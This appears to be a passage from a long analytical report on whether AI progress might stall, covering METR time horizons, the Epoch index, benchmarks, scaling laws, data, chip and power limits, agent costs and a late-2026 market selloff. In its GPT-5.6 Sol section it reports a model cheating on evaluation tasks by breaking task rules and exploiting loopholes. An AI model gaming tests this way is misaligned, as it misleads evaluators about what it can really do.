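Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how METR measured the time humans need for each task. It calls the tasks contrived and says the people METR timed were a very small, biased sample of its peers. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long, since its contractors know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. But if every task takes half as long as METR believes, every horizon is double what it should be and the doubling time is unchanged. The criticism therefore weakens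 the claim that a model can do a day's work more than it weakens the claim that models keep improving. It would affect the trend if the error grew with task length, and METR cannot rule that out. In January it had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

### Competing doubling times

People quote three doubling times for METR's time horizon: 196 days from 2019 on, 131 days from 2023 on, and 89 days from 2024 on. At those rates, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave the slowest rate as its main result but noted that growth might have sped up since 2024.

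Part of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in the test tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though no model had changed. METR thinks the new suite is better, but says its new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

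Whether progress appears to have slowed also depends on the required success rate. The post *METR Time Horizons* describes something like stagnation in METR's 80% horizons after GPT-4, then a burst while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3 in 2025. A sceptic could have used the 80% chart that year to report a slowdown from METR's own data. Newer values fit that reading poorly, since the 80% horizon rose from 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, although these intervals also overlap.

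### The March correction and the 16-hour limit

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty for steep curves had made every model's curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the horizon. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.6's falling from about 14.5 hours to 12.

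The correction hardly changes the trend. If horizons double every four months, they recover from a 20% cut in less than six weeks. The correction also generally raised 80% horizons. Together with the new suite, it raises Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon from the 27 minutes METR first reported to 49, so the model was more reliable than its early results implied.

METR then looked for other choices that might matter as much, and found several. Excluding tasks that anyone can look up online lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. In one experiment, METR pretended that Claude Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This makes the model strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model sometimes fails trivial tasks, and the formula can only fit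 those failures with a flatter curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Most of the alternatives lower the newest models' horizons, but generally keep them within METR's intervals.

METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. If a model passes nearly all the tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data.

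If the horizon has kept growing since Mythos Preview, it reached about 41 hours by early December at the slowest of METR's three rates, or about 115 hours at the fastest. Both figures exceed the length of METR's longest task, so METR could not tell the two rates apart using its task suite.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and met a problem that longer tasks would not solve. It detected more cheating, meaning breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which puts Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes puts it at more than 270 hours.

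Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may set the horizon too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out these attempts, which looks fairer, removed the data for several of the long tasks that METR needed to find Sol's upper limit. The resulting estimate was 71 hours. R&D World gives the interval as 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

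Mythos Preview had scored 17.4 hours two months earlier. The later model's attempts could therefore have been reported as a decline if cheating counted as failure, or as a fifteenfold increase if it counted as success. METR considers none of the three figures robust. When Metavert checked the data in October, METR had published no horizon for any newer frontier model.

Cheating also affects the earlier part of the series. Metavert cites a May report from METR in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If evaluators check more strictly each year, measured horizons will grow more slowly even if the models are improving just as fast.

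### The Epoch index since GPT-5

The Epoch index has no such ceiling, because Epoch can keep adding harder tests to it. The scale is set so that GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model 167 in September 2026. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends from published data, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Scores rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, and by about 19 a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2.

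Epoch AI measured the earlier pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Before that, the index rose more slowly. In another analysis, using data up to late 2025, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and found that the best score grew about 90% faster afterwards. So the index began rising faster in 2024 and has since kept that pace or sped up slightly.

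The last seven points, from Astra to Fable 5.2, came in little more than two months. That gain is too small to show a new acceleration, since Epoch's 90% intervals for a single model are about 3 to 7 points wide. The two scores also come from different editions of the index, which Epoch refits whenever it adds models and tests. Refitting can shift older scores by a few points. GPT-4, for instance, has 125.8 points in one edition and 122 on Globaia's chart. GPT-5 stays at 150 in every edition, so the 24-point rise since August 2025 is more reliable than the jump since September.

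Epoch's figures also show that progress with one method can slow while the field as a whole speeds up. Models without reasoning training have gained only 6 points a year since September 2024, whereas the best score was rising by roughly 7 or 8 points a year before the change in 2024. An analyst who followed only these models would therefore have reported a slight slowdown.

### How the index could mislead

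An index of this kind could hide a slowdown. It can include only what tests measure, and most tests have answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on problems with checkable answers, so gains in mathematics and code may keep the index rising while progress elsewhere slows. Developers also raise the index when they train models to do well on the tests. Models can also score higher by using more computing power on each question, in which case part of the rise comes from higher spending per question.

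Luck also pushes the line upwards, because the line shows the best score so far and never comes down. Suppose ten models are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 2.3 points too high, which is equal to two months of progress at the recent pace. This effect grows if companies release more models each year.

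The index could also show a slowdown when none has happened. If 5% of a test's questions have wrong answers in the key, a perfect model scores about 95%. The index's formula would treat that score as evidence that the model could still improve, and later models would score no higher. Epoch can prevent this by adding harder tests, but these take time to write. Faulty questions are common enough for this to matter. Epoch audited FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and found errors in 42% of them.

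The choice of curve can determine whether progress appears to have slowed. When Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had accelerated, it fitted several curves to the data, four of which could only be straight or bend upwards. Those curves suit a search for acceleration, but a search for a slowdown would have to add curves that can bend downwards, such as an S-curve. According to METR, before an S-curve starts to flatten, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of where it will level off.

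### FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and tests that run out

A hard benchmark is easier to understand than an index, but it stops measuring progress once models solve nearly all of it. Tier 4, the top level of FrontierMath, consists of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

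Scores on a test capped at 100% can level off even while models improve steadily. Suppose the odds of solving a problem rise tenfold every year. A best score of 5% would rise to 34%, 84%, 98% and 99.8% over the next four years, with yearly gains of about 29, 50, 14 and 2 points. On a chart, this steady improvement would look like progress taking off, slowing down and stopping.

Flat scores are stronger evidence of a stall when they are in the middle of a test's scale. If the best score on a sound test stayed at 40% for a year, models would be failing to improve despite having plenty of room to do so. One test to watch for this is EBR-bench, which Epoch introduced in July 2026. It uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from its own attempts, and Mantell and Stewart reported at the time that models struggle to. If new models kept failing this test while saturating every other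 one, the field would have stalled in one ability rather than in general.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, also tests learning during the test itself. It places the model in small game-like environments, all of which people can solve, without explaining the rules. The foundation reports a best score of 0.5% at the release in March 2026, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On the same day as the 62.7% result, it also published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

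The two Astra scores differ because they come from different harnesses. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory over a long game. The 99.9% may matter more to a customer who gets those features with the model, but a trend needs the 62.7% because it can be compared across developers and models. If the chart showed 99.9% for September and the next model scored 80% on the Standard harness, a large improvement would look like a fall.

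A chart can also flatten because its data are old. In November, Globaia's page listed FrontierMath at 52%, although Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier two months earlier.

### OpenAI's own tasks

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, thinks these charts are wrong about real work. He expects very rapid AI progress, but no sudden explosion. His evidence is a rare look at how agents perform on the jobs researchers give them.

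In September OpenAI published agents' success rates on such jobs from January to July 2026, grouped by how long the jobs would take a person. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that the agents finished only 86% of the shortest jobs, those under 15 minutes, without human help. He estimates an 80% success rate on jobs of about 15 minutes. July's results were close to the average for the whole period, so on his reading unaided performance was flat.

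By contrast, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) finds that success rates generally rose across several of the groups over the same months. But agents needed a lot of steering, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs involved at least one human intervention. Naam counts only unaided success, so he and OpenAI can both be right.

Comparing July with the seven-month average is also an imprecise way to detect growth. If the horizon had doubled every four months, July's value would have been only about 1.7 times the average, or 25 minutes instead of 15. If it had doubled every seven months, July's value would have been 20 minutes. OpenAI estimates human times and uses an AI system to judge success, so a five-minute difference could easily go undetected. A ten-minute difference should be easier to detect, so its absence is some evidence against a four-month doubling time.

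A more serious difficulty is that OpenAI's researchers choose which jobs to delegate, and OpenAI says they now delegate harder ones. This can lower the overall success rate even if the agents get better at every kind of job. In an invented example, agents in January succeed on 95% of routine jobs and 60% of tricky ones, and 80% of the jobs are routine, so the overall rate is 88%. By July they succeed on 97% and 75%, but half the jobs are now tricky, so the overall rate is 86%. Sorting jobs by length removes only part of this effect, because two jobs that take a person ten minutes can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI has not published the data needed to correct for it.

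OpenAI updated its figures in November with a longer series and a revised method. Google had by then published a similar chart for one period. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to estimate the length of job that AI completes 80% of the time, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. By his account, the job length at OpenAI grew between June and October, but far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

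Naam compares these figures with a rule of thumb that METR's horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to what METR measured. The rule gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to a task. By one estimate that Naam mentions, an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, so sixteen minutes for an OpenAI researcher might be well over two hours on METR's scale. That would reduce the gap to a factor of about three or four. The rule is also untested on the newest models, since METR has no reliable horizons for them.

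The likelihood of a stall depends most on whether the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay progress on real work by five doublings, or around 20 months at the recent pace. Naam says the gap is widening rapidly, and if he is right, rising test scores are becoming a worse guide to AI's use in research. His claim is based on a few months at one company, but it is worth taking seriously because no other public data come as close to the work in question.

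The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure that falls between tests and daily work. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that a further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to do better. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. By this measure, models have improved but are still poor value on a hard research problem once the easy ideas have been used.

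### A test of a stall

A usable test can start from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on the Epoch index in November 2026. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the best model of November 2027 will score about 188. A best score below 181 would be a serious slowdown, with growth at less than half its recent rate, and a score below 177 would be close to a stall. The 2026 and 2027 scores should come from the same edition of the index, and the best models of at least three developers should show the same slowdown, since any one company can have a bad year.

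The test needs a full year because the scores are noisy. If a typical 90% interval is 5 points wide, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 2 points. Progress at full speed and at half speed would differ by less than 2 points after three months, too little to detect, but by 7 points after twelve.

Falling below the line would not be enough to show that progress had slowed, because other things can flatten the index. The tests might have become too easy to measure further progress, so analysts would have to check that scores had also flattened on sound benchmarks where the best score is between, say, 20% and 80%. Developers might also have better models they have not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times in one of the company's own reports, because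 METR included unreleased models. An outside evaluator with similar access would therefore have to look at internal scores at more than one company. Analysts would also have to rule out shelved releases, paused training runs and cuts in the computing power that models get for each answer.

Models might also have stalled while the index kept rising because developers trained towards the tests or paid for more computing per question. Private tests, run at a fixed cost per task, would guard against both. A company could also keep a few hundred of the jobs its researchers requested in January 2026 and give the same jobs to every new model. Changes in what researchers request could then no longer hide an improvement. If unaided success on those jobs stayed flat for a year while the index rose, Naam would have a much stronger case.

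## Will data, chips, power or returns to scale run out?

A rising index doesn't show how long developers can keep it rising. Much of the improvement has come from larger training runs. The computing power used in the largest runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and recent estimates put the growth at four- to fivefold a year. Five more years of fivefold growth would make training runs about 3,000 times larger than today's. Developers would need enough chips, electricity and data for that, and the models would have to earn back the expense. If any of these fell short, progress could slow, but it would stall only if developers also found no other way to improve their models.

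### A million times the compute

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that error falls as a power law when the training set grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then measured similar curves for language models. For training compute they found roughly

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

where L is the error in predicting text, C is compute and C₀ is a constant. To halve the error, a developer has to multiply compute by

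2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000.

If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes ln(1,050,000) / ln 5, or about 8.6 years.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, centres Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) on how much more compute each GPT model used than the last. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people who had to spend 70 times more for each visible improvement would conclude that their method was failing. Ord calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He thinks AI's progress has been impressive for the time it took, but not for the money spent.

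Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formula had to fail eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly and the error can't reach zero. They estimated that it would fail at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, which is past that point even if the estimate was ten times too low. Yet OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to accurately predict its final error on a set of code. OpenAI's formula included a floor for the error, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts. So the field had to replace the original formula, but models kept improving.

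Adding a floor changes the calculation considerably. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, nearly all studies that fit a curve without a floor find an exponent of about 0.05. With a floor, the exponent is larger but applies only to the error above it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated separate exponents of around 0.3 for model size and data, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes. Because training compute is proportional to the product of the two, its exponent is about half as large, or 0.15. Halving the error above the floor then takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100 times the compute, which is less than three years of fivefold annual growth.

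The two formulas can describe the same measurements. Suppose the floor is 1.7, which was Kaplan and colleagues' rough guess in the units they used, and a model's error is 2.74. Ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11% under either formula. With 10,000 times the compute, the first formula gives 1.73 and the second 1.96. If the floor is 1.7, no amount of compute can halve an error of 2.74. The million-fold figure is a poor guide to how much compute future progress will need, because it extends a curve that has to flatten before that point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models for this reason.

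### Prediction error and correct answers

Customers pay for correct answers rather than low prediction error, and the share of correct answers can improve much faster. If a model has to get ten digits right to solve a sum, and its chance on each digit rises from 80% to 95%, its share of correct sums rises from 11% (0.8^10) to 60% (0.95^10). Some researchers argue that abilities seem to appear suddenly partly because tests give no credit for near misses. Others reply that near misses are often useless in practice, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which smoother measure would have predicted the jump.

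The link can also fail in the other direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how well error during training predicts performance on actual tasks, and found that the simple trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases.

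Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims that enthusiasts often conflate: that error falls as a power of compute, and that new abilities will emerge as error falls. Experiments can refute only the first, because the second doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. Investors therefore can't use a scaling law to predict future products, and sceptics can't infer from a slow fall in error that abilities will improve slowly.

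### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, who served on the AI100 panel that thinks scaling is reaching its limits, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Her main evidence is that small models now regularly beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that Hooker found the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as instruction fine-tuning and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers.

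But the models differ less in compute than in parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, despite having less than a twentieth of its parameters. Hooker also compares newer small models with older large ones. These comparisons are good evidence that methods have improved, but they can't show that a large model built with the new methods would be no better than a small one.

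*Algorithmic progress in language models* found that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, with a margin of error from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year for initial training to tenfold for the whole of development. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and even the million-fold increase takes about five years.

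*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the warning that algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute. Its experiments and estimates account for a 6,930-fold gain over the same eleven years, or about 2.2-fold a year. Most of that came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with compute. The improvements that help equally at every scale add up to less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago, reports that the improvements that matter most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check.

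By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, if efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year and compute did not grow, the Epoch index would rise by 6.5 × ln 1.5, or about 2.6 points a year, which would be close to a stall. The estimate covers only initial training, so better reinforcement learning could add to it. Still, this is the clearest way a shortage of chips or power could do more than slow progress, because the shortage would also remove much of the gain that accelerationists expect from better methods.

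### How much text is left

Kaplan and colleagues thought developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models and little on more data, so a thousandfold increase in compute would call for about 6 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, which raises that figure to about 30. Their view became the accepted one, and it made the supply of text a much more pressing concern.

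Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that supply, with figures since updated to 2024. They put the text on the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, though it could be anywhere from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They believe developers can use only 10% to 40% of it without making models worse. But training on the same text several times can be worth as much as having three to five times more of it, so the two adjustments roughly cancel. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they reach a usable stock of about 400 trillion after

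ln(400/10) / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years,

which is 2028. Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 2026 to 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate conflicts with LeCun's statement that 20 to 30 trillion tokens are almost all the public text there is. Even if only a tenth of the indexed web is usable, their estimate leaves about 50 trillion tokens before any text is repeated in training. LeCun may have meant high-quality text, for which there is no agreed standard.

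Ten times as much text would postpone the date of exhaustion by only 2.6 years, because demand grows so fast. Private messages, images and video could therefore help only briefly if datasets keep growing this fast. Running out of new public text would not stop training, but developers would get smaller gains from larger models and would have more reason to improve the data they have. In 2023 Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would make scaling stagnate.

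### Problems in place of text

Developers can also generate training data. Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had experimented with large amounts of synthetic data, but that there would be "something very strange" if the best way to train a model was to feed it a quadrillion tokens of machine-written text (Fortune (2024)). A model trained on unfiltered model output can also learn the mistakes in it. Synthetic data is more useful when developers check it, for example by running generated code or having a stronger model correct the answers.

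Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs problems and graders rather than human writing. It has already gone a long way towards replacing new text in mathematics and programming, where the largest recent gains have been. It is a much less effective replacement in subjects where nobody can write a reliable grader.

Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute relative to how much the model learns. In initial training, the model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether it passed or failed, which is at most one bit of information. This was manageable while reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as initial training, making it ten times larger adds about 9% to the total. If the two use equal compute, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as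 large. Reinforcement learning can therefore help developers work around a shortage of text, but it makes their need for chips and electricity more urgent.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer reasoning well, so much of the recent progress has raised the price per task. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* measures the cost of running an agent on a task, divided by the hours a person would need for it.

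Ord estimates, from a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, that OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour at the task length where it was cheapest. On 90-minute tasks, the limit of its 50% horizon, it cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Each attempt at that length cost $525 and half of them failed, so each success cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

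If costs keep rising like this, METR's trend shows what AI can do regardless of price, and affordable AI is further behind than the chart suggests. Ord admits that his sample is small and that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, which may be several times too high. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that longer tasks would cost more anyway, as they do when people do them. The rise in cost is a problem only if AI becomes more expensive relative to a person doing the same task.

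Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that high costs don't last. The price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, because developers train smaller models to match older large ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips improve. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million, at about a third of the cost. According to CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, OpenAI has claimed an even faster fall, of 99% in 18 months. If prices fell fivefold a year, o3's $350 would drop to the engineer's $120 in about eight months.

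Epoch's point implies that Ord's obstacle is only a delay, but the delay could grow. If each year's best models are twice as expensive at launch, relative to human labour, as the previous year's, and prices then fall fivefold a year, each generation will take five months longer to become affordable than the last. The ability of affordable models would then advance at about 70% of the frontier's pace. Epoch also concedes that prices may fall more slowly in future, and that small models are often more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

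The dispute is also about how much reinforcement learning itself improves a model. Ord calculated from OpenAI's chart for o1 that 10,000 times more of this training improves competition mathematics scores as much as 100 times more inference compute. Epoch considers the evidence thin because the chart has only a few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from its horizontal axis. In another study, a better training method more than doubled the gain from each increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale.

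Developers can also use inference compute to improve later models. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes between using it to answer customers' questions and using it inside the laboratory as part of training. If a developer uses expensive reasoning to produce good answers and trains the next model on them, later users get some of the benefit without paying for that reasoning.

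### Memory, chips and the grid

Developers can get around most of these limits by using more compute, so the supply of compute matters more than any of them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI processors. These processors need very fast memory because they have to read a model's parameters repeatedly as they generate text. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its whole output for 2026. A new memory factory takes two years or more to build and equip, so high prices can't end a shortage quickly.

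Chip supply has still been growing fast. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 106% higher than a year earlier, though some of that may reflect higher prices. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to limit growth to what factories can deliver than to stop it. Well before the largest training run stopped growing, a shortage would also force companies to choose between serving customers, running experiments and training new models.

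Electricity is harder to expand at the pace developers want. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Suppose the largest training run needs a site of that size today, its compute grows fivefold a year, and chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year. Its power then has to grow 5/1.4, or about 3.6-fold, a year:

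946 MW × 3.57³ ≈ 43,000 MW after three years.

That is nearly a tenth of average US electricity use, for one training run. Companies can spread a run over several sites or make it last longer, but these measures would not sustain fivefold growth for many years.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That is growth of about 15% a year, to an average demand of 108,000 megawatts. The imaginary run above, in late 2029, would use about 40% of that power while it lasted. The April 2025 projection may prove too low, but nobody expects the grid to grow severalfold in three years. The agency found that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies and that waiting times for transformers had doubled in three years. Some developers avoid the queue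 for a grid connection by generating power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. Others may face local voters who don't want the data centre at all.

Power could well become a constraint before text does. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that training a model on the whole stock of public text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Even if chips managed an optimistic 10¹² useful operations per joule, a 120-day run would draw about 4,800 megawatts, five times as much power as Colossus 2 has.

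AI progress would slow but not stop if the power available for it stopped growing. If chips still became 1.4 times as efficient each year and algorithms three times as efficient, the Epoch index would rise by 6.5 × ln(1.4 × 3), or about 9 points a year, instead of 17. Past warnings about electricity were wrong because they ignored such improvements. Marcus once cited a manuscript, to which he was contributing, that estimated that mastering a test called Big Bench by scaling would take over a quarter of American electricity consumption in 2022. Later models did well on the test's hardest tasks without using anywhere near that much electricity.

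### Which limit could bind first

The dates below assume that demand for compute keeps growing about fivefold a year. They show when a limit could slow developers down, and none of them is a forecast of a stall.

| Limit | When it could bind | What could relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and processors | Already | New factories, after two years or more; more efficient chips |
| Cost of running the newest agents | At each release, for perhaps a year | Smaller models and cheaper chips |
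| Power and grid connections | Already at some sites; around 2028–2029 for the largest runs | On-site generation; training across several sites |
| Public human text | 2026–2032, most likely 2028 | Private and synthetic data; reinforcement learning |
| Returns to scale | No fixed date; when the next tenfold increase costs more than it earns | Better algorithms |

Sceptics such as Hooker and Marcus rely mainly on the last two rows. A shortage of text and a slow fall in error are good reasons to think simply enlarging old models would disappoint, but weaker reasons to expect a stall, since developers have already changed what they train models on and how. LeCun's argument doesn't depend on any of these limits, because he thinks language models would fall short of human intelligence even with unlimited chips.

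The cost of running agents matters most to realists. A hospital or a small firm can't plan around a capability that costs more than its staff, and it may wait a year or two for the price to fall before it begins to reorganise. But an AI company can afford $350 an hour for an agent that speeds up its own research, so high running costs would slow adoption more than they would slow the research feedback loop.

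Shortages of chips and power are the nearest limits and the most serious threat to the accelerationist case. That case still holds if growth in compute slows, provided AI researchers can raise efficiency with small experiments. If the best improvements depend on large experiments, as Josephson's work suggests, the feedback loop would slow as data centre construction slows.

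## Would a financial crash stop progress?

In the autumn of 2026, investors became less willing to fund data centres. A fall in share prices could delay better models if companies bought fewer chips, but it wouldn't make existing models worse. Any delay would take a year or more to appear, and the largest companies could keep spending for some time after investors lost enthusiasm.

### From the October record to early December

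US stocks peaked on 6 October 2026, when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, closed at 7,818.93 and the Nasdaq Composite at 27,599.79 (La Nación, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/6/2026*, 2026). Three weeks later, investors were nervous about the cost of AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that its spending had run even further ahead of the cash it was earning. Its shares fell about 12% on 29 October, their worst day on record (Ma, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, 2026).

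Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, and many local ballots included measures to restrict data centres. An analyst at Interactive Brokers told Agence France-Presse that the vote "really turned the tide" (via Daily Sabah).

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom*, published in The Korea Times, describes Huang resigning as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The resignation is unconfirmed, and the article may be a hypothetical scenario. In its account, Nvidia's shares fell more than 12% in early trading, but those of its rivals AMD and Broadcom rose, and the Nasdaq finished the week 2.3% higher.

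The worst losses came in the week after. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, but its shares fell. Anthropic raised $91 billion in the largest stock-market flotation ever, selling its shares at $83. They began trading on 19 November, gained 17% that day and lost 8.5% the next.

On Friday 20 November the Nasdaq fell 5.3%, which brought its loss for the week to 10%, according to the closing figures in La Nación. The selling was worldwide, and Taiwanese shares lost 17% in the week. The Bulgarian outlet Fakti mistakenly gives 5.3% as the Nasdaq's fall for the week. The Korea Times' *Nasdaq falls as Anthropic fails to rekindle AI optimism* (2026) gives a fall of only 2.37% for the day because it was published before the heaviest selling.

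Nvidia's board brought Huang back on 23 November, under pressure from President Trump. Nvidia's shares closed up more than 31%, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, and the market then had its best week in more than a year. Anthropic's shares briefly traded below $83 that week but were at $110.76 by 1 December. Nvidia's were still about 34% below their October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

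| Close | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Russell 2000 (smaller companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 27,600 | 7,819 | 2,830 |
| 6 November | 24,579 (−10.9%) | 7,377 (−5.7%) | 2,754 (−2.7%) |
| 13 November | 25,136 (−8.9%) | 7,562 (−3.3%) | 2,790 (−1.4%) |
| 20 November | 22,618 (−18.1%) | 6,910 (−11.6%) | 2,582 (−8.8%) |
| 27 November | 24,130 (−12.6%) | 7,297 (−6.7%) | 2,750 (−2.8%) |
| 3 December | 24,773 (−10.2%) | 7,406 (−5.3%) | 2,779 (−1.8%) |

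The percentages show how far each value is below the 6 October close. The closing values come from La Nación, except those for 6 November, which were calculated from the weekly changes it published on 13 November.

### Interest rates, Nvidia and AI

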